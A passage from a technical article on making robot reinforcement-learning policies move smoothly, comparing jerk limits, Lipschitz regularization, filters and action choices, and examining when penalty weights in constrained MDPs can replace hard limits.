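At each control step, the policy network outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint. The calculation finds the lowest and highest accelerations that the joint can safely have at the next step, $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$, and places the output on that range:

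$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}).$$

The joint's acceleration changes linearly from its current value to the new one. Every possible network output produces a permitted motion, so even an untrained network's random outputs keep the joint within its limits.

A simplified example shows where the range comes from. Suppose the policy acts every 0.1 seconds, and the joint's limits are 2 rad/s on speed, 10 rad/s² on acceleration and 100 rad/s³ on jerk. It is moving at 1.5 rad/s and accelerating at 2.5 rad/s².

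The jerk limit allows the acceleration to change by at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 rad/s² in one step, so the next acceleration must lie between −7.5 and 12.5 rad/s². The acceleration limit lowers the upper end to 10 rad/s².

The speed limit takes more work. The speed at the next step will be

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,(\alpha_t + \alpha_{t+1}),$$

which stays within 2 rad/s if $\alpha_{t+1}$ is at most 7.5. But a joint that arrives at 2 rad/s while accelerating at 7.5 rad/s² is already in trouble. The jerk limit prevents its acceleration from dropping to zero at once, so its speed will climb to about 2.28 rad/s. Bringing a positive acceleration $\alpha$ to zero at the maximum jerk $J$ takes $\alpha/J$ seconds and adds $\alpha^2/(2J)$ to the speed. The safe condition is therefore

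$$v_t + \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,(\alpha_t + \alpha_{t+1}) + \frac{\alpha_{t+1}^2}{2J} \le V,$$

where $V$ is the speed limit. The highest acceleration that satisfies it is 5 rad/s². With that choice, the joint reaches 1.875 rad/s at the next step and peaks at exactly 2 rad/s.

The position limit requires looking further ahead. The highest safe acceleration is the one from which the hardest permitted braking brings the joint to rest exactly at its maximum angle $p_{\max}$. If $p_0$ and $v_0$ are the current angle and speed and $t^*$ is the moment the joint stops, then

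$$v_0 + \int_0^{t^*}\!\alpha(t)\,dt = 0, \qquad p_0 + v_0 t^* + \int_0^{t^*}\!\!\int_0^{t}\alpha(t')\,dt'\,dt = p_{\max}.$$

Kiemel and Kröger build the braking profile in stages. They calculate when the joint would reach its strongest permitted deceleration and move that moment to the next control step, because the network can only change its command then. They do the same for the moment the joint stops, which keeps the joint from oscillating near its limit. Finally, they solve for the starting acceleration. In the example, if the starting acceleration is 5 rad/s², the joint must turn at least another 0.58 radians (33 degrees) before it can stop. If it has less room, the safe maximum is below 5 rad/s².

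With enough room, the final acceleration range is −7.5 to 5 rad/s². An output of 0 gives −1.25 rad/s², and an output of 0.2 gives zero acceleration. The same output gives a different acceleration in another state, so the network needs each joint's position, speed and acceleration among its inputs.

Looking ahead like this ensures that a permitted choice exists at every later step. Kiemel and Kröger point out that an earlier method, which picks the nearest permitted action at each step, lacks this guarantee. They also tried Reflexxes, a motion library that assumes acceleration can change at any moment. At 300 decisions a second, Reflexxes produced almost the same motion as their method, but at 10 a second it exceeded both the position and speed limits. Their method takes 111 microseconds to compute per joint, or less than a millisecond for a seven-joint arm.

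The guarantee covers the size of the jerk but not how often it changes direction, so a policy can still shake the arm at the maximum jerk by alternating between the two ends of the permitted range. Kiemel and Kröger note that engineers can set the limits below the manufacturer's values to get smoother movement.

### How it compared with penalties

Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated KUKA arm with seven joints. The task was to move every joint as fast as possible, which pushes the arm towards its limits. They compared the method with two kinds of penalty. The hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded its position or speed limit. The soft penalty gradually reduced the reward once a joint passed 50% of either limit. They ran each trained policy for 1,000 five-second attempts. The violation rate is the percentage of attempts that broke a limit at least once.

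| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Violation rate | Highest position (limit = 1) | Highest speed (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe mapping | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe mapping | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
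| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The best possible average speed was 0.92, so the safe mapping barely reduced speed. The policy could work right up to the limits because it didn't need a safety margin.

The penalties were a weak baseline, though. The speed penalty started at half the speed limit even though the task rewarded speed, and one that started at 90% would probably have done better. The penalties also covered only position and speed, so the experiment provides little evidence about smoothness. It does show that a per-step limit can hold throughout training without reducing task performance, provided the engineer can calculate the safe range.

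A second task, following a path while keeping a ball in place on a plate, shows why the arm also has to follow its commands well. The arm succeeded in 0.5% of attempts when the policy made 240 decisions a second and in 99.4% when it made 20. The controller that carries out the commands behaves like a low-pass filter, so it followed slow changes in acceleration accurately but rapid ones poorly. Kiemel and Kröger then ran a policy at 20 decisions a second on a real arm without any extra correction for errors in the simulation. They credit this to the policy commanding accelerations instead of torques.

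The calculation treats each joint separately, which works for speed and jerk but not for torque or collisions, which depend on how all the joints move together. Kiemel and Kröger's follow-up, *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021), simulates each short piece of motion in advance and executes it only if it meets every safety requirement. The simulation requires a model of the whole robot and any obstacles.

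Learning on a constraint manifold also handles requirements that involve several joints, such as keeping a tool on a table. The joint positions that meet the requirement form a surface, or manifold, in the space of all joint positions. At each step, the controller calculates which joint velocities keep the robot on the manifold, and the policy can choose only among those. The engineer needs a formula for the requirement and its derivatives, plus a correction for drift, because real joints never follow commands exactly. The method restricts which way the robot moves but not how abruptly, so smooth motion still needs a limit on acceleration or jerk.

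### Making the policy less sensitive to its inputs

Other methods leave the range of commands alone and change how strongly the policy reacts. A policy $\pi$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for any two inputs $s$ and $s'$,

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

With a small $L$, a little sensor noise can only change the command a little.

The method that Mysore and colleagues used on their drone, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), encourages this with two extra terms in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises when it adjusts the network:

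$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert + \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert.$$

The first extra term penalizes changes in the action from one step to the next. The second compares the action in state $s_t$ with the action in $\bar{s}_t$, a copy of that state with random noise added.

A reward penalty on action rate has a similar purpose but acts less directly. The training algorithm can calculate exactly how each network parameter affects the CAPS terms, but it has to use trial and error to find behaviour that reduces a reward penalty. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that reward penalties can even increase oscillation when the task reward is sparse.

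Several methods of this kind have "constraint" in their names but use penalties in training. Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), for example, start from a formal limit on how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. Training then penalizes that sharpness, and the engineer sets the strength of the penalty, as Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. L2C2, short for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint", compares actions only between states about as far apart as two consecutive steps. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) classes it as a loss penalty, along with CAPS. Like a penalty in the reward, these methods don't guarantee a particular level of smoothness.

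Spectral normalisation does enforce a bound. A neural network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with a simple nonlinear function after each. A matrix $W$ can stretch a vector by at most a factor $\sigma(W)$, its largest singular value, and the usual nonlinear functions don't stretch anything. For a network with $n$ matrices, this gives

$$L \le \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_n).$$

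Three matrices with stretch factors of 4, 2 and 3 could together magnify a change in the input 24 times. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its stretch factor $\sigma(W)$, so the whole network can't magnify a change. The engineer can then multiply the last matrix by a coefficient to set a different bound.

Shin and colleagues applied this to TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid, with a policy that sets the torque of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. They calculated the bound on the policy's sensitivity for two settings of the coefficient, and the sensitivity stayed below each bound throughout training. They report performance comparable to LCP's gradient penalty, in simulation and on the robot, while using less graphics memory. The gradient penalty's memory use can force engineers to simulate fewer robots in parallel, which slows training.

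A policy with bounded sensitivity can still change its action abruptly if its inputs jump. Those inputs usually include joint speeds, which can change suddenly when a foot hits the ground. If one speed reading jumps by 3 rad/s, a policy with $L = 1$ may change its action by 3 units in one step. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) raises a similar objection for aircraft, arguing that a Lipschitz constant does not directly measure how control actions change over time in a physically meaningful way. Its method instead limits the change between successive actions, which relates directly to how fast an actuator can move.

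The bound can also rule out reactions the robot needs. If a robot must change its action by 0.5 when its body tilts by 0.1 radians, $L$ has to be at least 5. The same bound then applies during calm walking, where a much smaller one would suppress more noise. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) argues that early methods such as CAPS acted much like a single bound for all states and made policies less expressive than they needed to be. L2C2 and similar methods try to avoid this by smoothing the policy only over small neighbourhoods.

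### The 2024 benchmark

Christmann and colleagues compared seven of these methods with an ordinary policy on eight simulated tasks, training each nine times. They measured the smoothness of the commands with a frequency analysis:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the strength of the command signal at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the number of samples a second. Strong, fast oscillation gives a high value, so lower is smoother.

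The method they recommend most strongly combines L2C2 with LipsNet, a type of network layer that adjusts its own sensitivity to the input. They report that it made commands 26.8% smoother on average and reduced task performance by 2.8% at worst. Those figures leave out two of the eight tasks, Ant and Lunar Lander, because results there varied widely between methods. On Lunar Lander, the combination reduced the average return from 170 to −281, so it had essentially stopped doing the task. On Reacher, which the figures do include, the return fell from −6.05 to −6.27, a 3.6% loss that exceeds the reported worst case. Overall, the combination caused little loss of performance on six tasks, failed on Lunar Lander, and doubled the return on Ant.

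A smoothness score can be misleading by itself. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, spectral normalisation of only the output layer made the commands smooth because the hand barely did anything useful. The roughness score fell from 1.82 to 0.09, but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

Christmann and colleagues also ran all the methods on a real four-legged robot. When the robot followed speed commands, every method gave smoother control than the ordinary policy. In the other two tasks, imitating an animal's gait and standing on the hind legs, several methods were rougher than the ordinary policy. Varying the simulated robot's mass, friction and sensor noise during training already made control much smoother, which left less for the smoothing methods to improve. L2C2 and its combination with LipsNet did best overall. When someone lifted the robot or turned it over, it stopped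 moving under the combined method but oscillated rapidly in bursts under the ordinary policy.

### Newer results favour a simpler penalty

Ahn and colleagues argue that most of this complexity is unnecessary. Their method, CATS, keeps only the first CAPS term, which penalizes changes between consecutive actions, and steadily raises its weight from zero during training.

Ahn and colleagues drop the noise term because, they argue, the first term already has part of the same effect. Suppose two slightly different states can lead to the same next state. The first term pulls the action in each of them towards the action in that next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average squared change between consecutive actions. This protects against sensor noise only if nearby states often lead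 to the same next states, which they assume is common in robot control and then test.

The remaining penalty also restricts the policy less than a Lipschitz bound does. It discourages changes in the action only along the path the robot takes, while the bound discourages them in every direction, including those where a sharp reaction would earn reward.

The table gives some of their results with PPO, a standard training algorithm. Each cell shows the average return, then the roughness of the commands, measured as in the 2024 benchmark. LipsNet++ is a newer version of LipsNet that filters its inputs.

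| Task | Ordinary policy | CAPS | L2C2 | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411, 1.46 | 1,873, 1.22 | 1,262, 1.52 | 2,297, 0.27 | 2,973, 0.13 |
| Hopper | 2,658, 1.16 | 2,440, 0.47 | 2,704, 1.50 | 1,878, 0.54 | 3,002, 0.22 |
| Lunar Lander | 221, 0.21 | 206, 0.21 | 208, 0.21 | 135, 0.14 | 227, 0.19 |
| Pendulum | −218, 0.47 | −175, 0.42 | −185, 0.45 | −671, 0.55 | −184, 0.34 |
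| Walker | 3,510, 1.68 | 3,626, 0.51 | 3,342, 1.74 | 2,344, 0.99 | 4,071, 0.41 |

CATS had a higher average return than the ordinary policy on all five tasks, and was the smoothest on four. Results were similar with a second training algorithm, SAC. L2C2, one of the two methods that Christmann and colleagues recommend, was no smoother than the ordinary policy on four of the five tasks. Rankings of these methods evidently depend a lot on the tasks and settings, and CATS had an advantage because its own developers ran the tests. Some of its gains in return are well within the variation between training runs.

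The result still matters for the argument about design because CATS, which is just a penalty on the change in action whose weight follows a schedule, beat an elaborate network architecture on these tasks. Christmann and colleagues suspect that their combined method failed on Lunar Lander because training got stuck on smoothness too early, which a gradually rising weight is meant to prevent.

Nearly all of these methods act on the policy. *POISE* (2026) instead regularizes the critic, the network whose estimates of future reward guide changes to the policy.

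### Filters and the choice of action

A low-pass filter after the policy is simpler than any of these methods. Christmann and colleagues call filtering effective and common but list two drawbacks. The policy's raw output may oscillate even more, because the filter hides the oscillation. The filter also has memory, so the robot's next movement depends on earlier commands that may not be included in the policy's input.

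Filters also add delay. One filter that Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Action Residuals* averages the last four commands with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. It delays a steadily changing command by about 1.2 control steps, or 61 milliseconds at 20 steps a second. In their simulated task it reduced jerk by only 15%.

An engineer can get some of the same smoothing by changing what the policy commands. If the policy outputs a joint velocity, the joint's position is the running sum of those velocities, and this summing reduces fast variations. A velocity command that oscillates by 0.1 rad/s moves the joint back and forth by 0.016 radians at 1 Hz, but by only 0.0016 radians at 10 Hz.

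Azimi and colleagues compared four kinds of action on a real arm and found that joint-velocity commands produced the least jerk. The table gives medians for picking up a block and for pushing one.

| The policy commands | Jerk, picking (m/s³) | Time, picking (s) | Jerk, pushing (m/s³) | Distance pushed (m) | Collisions, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 16.0 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 0.405 | 8 |
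| Change in joint position | 52.6 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Velocity of the hand | 24.6 | 9.0 (no successes) | 24.9 | 0.000 | 2.5 |
| Change in hand position | 26.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 | 0.050 | 0 |

Besides the effect of summing, Azimi and colleagues point out that the gain on position errors (the stiffness) was larger on their arm than the gain on velocity errors. A fluctuation in a position command could therefore cause a larger jump in torque than the same fluctuation in a velocity command.

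The picking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the joint-velocity policy was also slower. If an arm follows the same path in 3.6 seconds instead of 2.1, its jerk falls by a factor of nearly five, which is more than the difference in jerk between the two joint-based policies. On the real arm, Azimi and colleagues also scaled the joint-velocity commands down to a fifth of their simulated size, while slightly enlarging the position changes. A script that moved the arm slowly, taking 15.9 seconds, produced a jerk of 11.4 m/s³, less than any learned policy.

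The pushing result is more convincing, because every attempt had the same 12-second limit and the joint-velocity policy pushed the block almost four times as far with less jerk. Joint-velocity policies also had the least jerk in simulation. The choice of action therefore probably does affect jerk, though it is unclear how much of the difference would remain at equal speed.

### Correcting a policy that already moves smoothly

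Policies that imitate human demonstrations usually produce fairly smooth motion but often fail at the task. Reinforcement learning can correct them, often by adding a learned correction directly to each action. Those corrections can be jittery, even if the original policy's actions were smooth.

Yu and colleagues apply the correction earlier. They freeze the imitation policy and compress its view of the scene into a short list of numbers $z$, usually 8 to 32 of them. A small second policy learns to shift that list:

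$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda\,\Delta z.$$

The frozen policy then turns the shifted list $\tilde{z}$ into a sequence of actions. Because the policy learned to produce such sequences from human demonstrations, the resulting movement tends to resemble a demonstrated one. This method is called Z-Perturbation Reinforcement Learning (ZPRL).

In a test on a real arm that had to place half an orange on a juicer, the hand's average jerk was 46.3 m/s³ with ZPRL and 87.8 m/s³ with direct corrections to the actions, over 20 attempts with each method. Jerk was 47% lower with ZPRL at the same average speed, and acceleration was half as high. But each method was trained only once on the real robot, so part of the gap could be luck.

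The comparison is with another way of correcting the policy, not with the original imitation policy. This distinction matters, for example, in a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg.

| Policy | Success rate | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Direct corrections | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Direct corrections with the filter above | 90.0% | 27.5 |
| Direct corrections with weak CAPS | 96.0% | 29.7 |
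| Direct corrections with strong CAPS | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| ZPRL | 98.7% | 19.7 |

ZPRL roughly doubled the jerk of the original imitation policy, while direct corrections tripled it. These figures cover only successful attempts, and the imitation policy may have succeeded mainly on easier ones, so the true increase could be smaller. Strong CAPS regularization matched ZPRL's smoothness but greatly reduced the success rate.

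ZPRL has no jerk limit, so smoothness depends on the frozen policy and on keeping the shift small. On the same task, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the final success rate during training from 98% to 74%, because the shifted list moved too far from anything the frozen policy was trained on. The method also can't teach the robot a movement missing from the demonstrations. For example, Yu and colleagues say that flattening bent banknotes before putting them in a wallet would take new demonstrations.

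### When something pushes back

All these methods control the command, but the robot's actual motion also depends on what it touches. Kiemel and Kröger's guarantee holds only for the commanded motion. If a person bumps the arm, or a walking robot's foot lands early, the joints can accelerate far beyond the limit even when the command is smooth. The calculated safe range may then be wrong too, because it assumes the joint will follow the planned acceleration.

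A smooth command can cause a forceful collision. In the pushing task, the joint-velocity policy had the least jerk and the most collisions, mainly because it hit the edges of the block hard. The position-based policies were gentler on contact because Azimi and colleagues had lowered the joint stiffness, so the joints could give way. For tasks with a lot of contact, joint stiffness may matter more than the smoothness of the command.

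A fixed jerk limit also applies in emergencies. In the earlier example, a limit of 100 rad/s³ means a joint needs 0.2 seconds to go from full acceleration to full deceleration. That is acceptable for an arm moving through free space. For a legged robot with a 50 Hz controller, it is ten control steps, and a stumbling robot may not have that long. A policy trained with a penalty can take one violent step to avoid falling. A built-in limit has to be loose enough for the worst stumble, which again raises the problem of using one limit for both stairs and flat ground.

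## Whether a penalty weight can always replace a limit

One mathematical question in the dispute between limits and penalties is whether training with some penalty weight would always lead to the same policy as finding the best one within a jerk limit. If so, a limit is only a more convenient way of choosing a weight. For limits on average jerk, such a weight does exist in a precise sense, but that sense lets the robot choose at random between rough and gentle motion, which few engineers want.

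### When the right weight exists

A penalty weight can replace a limit when a robot earns more return by moving more roughly, but with diminishing gains. For example, if the best return it can earn at jerk $c$ is $4\sqrt{c}$, then with a jerk limit of 4 its best return is 8. A penalty weight of 1 gives the same result, because $4\sqrt{c} - c$ is highest where its slope, $2/\sqrt{c} - 1$, is zero, at $c = 4$. The right weight is the slope of the return curve at the limit, or how much return one more unit of jerk would add. A Lagrange multiplier would settle at the same value.

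Ramirez and colleagues prove the general version for convex problems, where the task loss and the cost both curve upwards or run straight. Any point where their weighted sum is flat must therefore be its lowest point. The constrained optimum is such a point when the weight is the right multiplier, and it is the only lowest point if the task loss curves upwards everywhere.

Reinforcement learning is not convex in this way. If one policy steers left around a table and another steers right, averaging their actions sends the robot into the table. But if the robot picks one of the two policies at random with equal probability, its expected return and costs are the averages of theirs. The duality theory of CMDPs, which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, builds on this fact. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon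 and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for continuous states and actions.

For each weight $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value that any policy can give the Lagrangian, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$.

A policy within the limit has $J_c(\pi) \le d$, so its return can't exceed $D(\lambda)$. Every weight therefore gives an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best return itself. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero under three conditions:

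- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- Some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.
- The policy may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities.

The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the (discounted) share of time that the robot spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, some third policy has shares halfway between theirs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) constructs this policy from the halfway shares. In each state, the policy chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's portion of the time spent in the state. The set of achievable returns and costs is therefore convex, so a straight line can touch its edge at any cost limit, and the slope of that line is the penalty weight.

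### Brisk, medium and slow

Suppose training can produce only three policies, and the engineer wants an average jerk cost of at most 5. Each policy's score is its return minus its weighted jerk cost.

| Policy | Return | Jerk cost | Score, weight 0.6 | Score, weight 2/3 | Score, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 8 | 5.20 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 5 | 4.50 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
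| Slow | 6 | 2 | 4.80 | 4.67 | 4.60 |

The brisk policy scores highest at weights below 2/3, and the slow policy scores highest at weights above that. The medium policy never scores highest, because it outscores the brisk policy only at weights above 0.83 and the slow policy only at weights below 0.5.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows mixing. A robot that tosses a coin before each run and then moves briskly or slowly has an average return of 8 and an average cost of 5. It meets the limit and has a higher return than medium. The lowest upper bound is also 8, at a weight of 2/3, so the gap is zero. If the robot may not mix, its best return within the limit is 7.5 and the gap is 0.5.

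But half of the mixed robot's runs have a cost of 8, so the mix fails if the limit of 5 is meant to stop any single run from damaging the gearbox. Medium's return is 0.5 lower, but it keeps every run within the limit. Random behaviour is also hard to defend to customers or investigators. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability, and gives autonomous driving as an example.

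A robot that doesn't randomise can lose more task reward than it does here. The same post describes a problem with two starting positions, left and right, where only the first move counts. On the right, the robot earns 1 in task reward and 1 on a second measure, which must not average below zero across both starts. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 in task reward but lose 1 on the second measure. If it starts on the left three-quarters of the time and moves in one-third of those cases, it averages 0.5 in task reward and exactly meets the requirement. Without randomising, it must always stay when it starts on the left, and it averages 0.25.

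An engineer who accepts mixing policies still can't get the right mixture from the weight alone. At a weight of 2/3, brisk, slow and every mixture of the two score 4.67, so maximizing the score doesn't select an equal mixture over always being brisk. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best constrained policies are always among the top-scoring policies at the right weight, but other policies may tie with them. A tie is unavoidable whenever the best constrained policy has to be random, because some non-random policy always gets the top score in an ordinary single-reward problem.

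### An example where the right weight leads away from the answer

Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. For a robot, $x$ can represent how hard it drives its joints, $\cos x$ its task error and $\sin x$ its roughness. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the error is 0.87.

With a fixed weight $w$, training minimises $\cos x + w \sin x$. On this range the curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If the weight is below 1, that end is $x = \pi/2$, where roughness is 1, twice the limit, and if the weight is above 1, it is $x = 0$, where the robot is perfectly smooth but has the largest possible error. The multiplier that corresponds to the limit of 0.5 is 0.577, but with that weight the best solution within the limit is at the top of the arch, where the penalised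 objective is highest.

The answer lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, just as medium does. Tossing a coin to choose between the two ends would again do better on average, with a roughness of 0.5 and an error of 0.5. But $x$ stands for the settings of one model, which can have only one value at a time. The example therefore applies to systems that can't randomise, and doesn't contradict the CMDP theorem.

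Changing the weight during training doesn't solve the problem by itself. Under the plain multiplier rule, $x$ slides off the top of the arch towards one end, the weight changes in response and pushes $x$ back, and $x$ overshoots. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on the limit, $x$ either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end.

In the oscillator equation that Stooke and colleagues derived, the damping is the curvature of the weighted sum, which is negative on an arch. At the answer for a limit of 0.5, the damping is −1.15, so any oscillation grows. The proportional term in their damped rule adds $\beta \cos^2 x$, or $0.75\beta$ there, so the damping becomes positive once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues set $\beta$ to 12 and reached the right answer at every limit they tested. In effect, the proportional term adds a penalty on the squared distance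 from the limit, which bends the top of the arch into a bowl.

### Giving the policy its multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found a similar failure in a small reinforcement learning problem. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The robot can solve this simply by choosing between its two options with a coin toss at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

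No fixed weights lead training to the correct policy. Let a step at the base earn 1 and a step at the two sites earn $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the robot stays at the first site forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same, so the correct one is among the best but training can't identify it. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more broadly that a reward that depends only on the state and action, and not on time, can't express the goals in a class of problems that includes CMDPs.

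Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers an input to the policy. During training, the policy is given many multiplier values and learns the best behaviour for each. While the robot runs, the usual multiplier rule keeps updating them, so they record how far the robot has fallen behind its requirements.

With the three policies, suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and, after each run, we subtract 5 from the cost and add 0.1 times the result to the multiplier. The robot is brisk for three runs, which raises the multiplier to 0.9. That is above 2/3, so the robot is slow in the fourth run and the multiplier falls to 0.6. The robot then alternates between brisk and slow runs, and its average cost approaches 5 without any coin tosses.

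Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and that the average reward comes as close to the best possible as the engineer likes if the multipliers change slowly enough. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's measurements of its own averages are unbiased. In a simulation that required spending at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time in four different regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

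They also tried continuing ordinary multiplier training instead. In the two-site problem, the policy took about 8,000 rounds of ten steps to respond after its multiplier crossed the switching point, because it had to relearn the other behaviour each time. Their own policy had already learned both behaviours and switched immediately.

For smooth motion, this remedy has the same drawback as mixing. The robot gets the average right by alternating between rough and gentle runs, without ever producing a medium one.

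### Limits on every run or every step

An engineer who wants medium can set a stricter limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constraint that requires the accumulated cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, meaning in practically every run. Neither the coin-tossing robot nor the alternating one meets this requirement, so medium is the best policy.

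A fixed weight can enforce this limit too, if the penalty applies only to the excess over 5 in each run. Brisk then scores $10 - 3w$, while medium and slow keep their full returns of 7.5 and 6. Medium wins at every weight above 0.83, and mixing doesn't help because the penalty applies to each brisk run separately. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism. But the engineer still has to choose a limit, because this penalty includes one.

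The policy's inputs must also include a running total of how much of its allowance the robot has used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways of using this total. Sootla and colleagues (2022) set the reward to minus infinity once the allowance runs out, because they aim to satisfy the limit in every run. The newer method keeps the change in reward bounded, which makes it possible to prove how quickly training improves.

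Per-step limits, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls instantaneous constraints, are the easiest to replace with penalties. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, for failures that must never happen, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and larger penalties don't harm it. For example, if exceeding an acceleration limit could never gain the robot more than 20 in return, a penalty of 21 removes the incentive, and so does a penalty of 2,000. The engineer usually can't calculate the smallest penalty that works, but only needs one that is large enough.

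That reasoning holds only if some policy can avoid violations completely. A walking robot may exceed its acceleration limit whenever a foot hits a stone, whatever its policy does. A very large penalty would then favour the policy with the fewest violations, which might be one that stands still. When occasional violations are unavoidable, the weight again sets a trade-off between violations and task performance.

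Limits on the probability that a run contains any violation fall between average and per-step limits. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid and a small drone with a method that accepts such limits, and point out that they are not equivalent to limits on an expected total. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, a robot that violates its limit at every step in one run out of 100 averages ten violations per run, as does a robot that violates it at ten steps in every run. But 99% of the first robot's runs are clean, meaning free of violations, and none of the second's are. A strict enough average limit can still guarantee a given share of clean runs. For example, if the average is at most 0.01 violations per run, at least 99% of runs must be clean. However, that limit would also reject a robot that had two violations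 in one run out of 100, even though 99% of its runs are clean.

### Neural networks and noisy sensors

The theorem assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to actions, while a neural network can only approximate them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $\epsilon$ be the network's largest error, over all states, in reproducing the ideal action probabilities. The loss is at most $200\epsilon$ if rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the multiplier is 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. An error of 0.01 then reduces the return by no more than 2, out of a possible 100.

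They caution that the networks in common use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. In a state where the brisk policy would move a joint's target by 0.3 radians and the slow policy by 0.1, such a network can only spread its actions around one centre, so it can't choose 0.3 half the time and 0.1 the other half. It might settle near 0.2, which could work like the medium policy or be worse than all three, so the theorem gives little assurance here.

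Sensor noise and other small disturbances can make random policies unnecessary. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018), Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that non-random policies can match the averages of any random policy if the robot never has a positive probability of being in any one exact state. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), Rozada, Ding and colleagues consider this condition mild for physical systems and use it to prove that the duality gap is zero even without randomising.

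This doesn't help the medium move either, because a non-random policy can use the noise as a coin flip. For example, it could make the brisk move when the fifth decimal place of the body's tilt is even, and the slow move when it is odd. The averages match, but individual runs can still exceed the limit. Engineers also don't want such a policy, since they try to make their policies insensitive to noise. Rozada and colleagues warn that knowing the right multiplier may still not be enough to recover the policy. Their method adds a small penalty on large actions to break ties, which slightly changes the optimum.

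The duality gap can also be positive when a limit must hold for the worst case in a range of possible dynamics, such as all plausible floor frictions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive but disappears when the dynamics are known exactly.

### What equivalence means without the right weight

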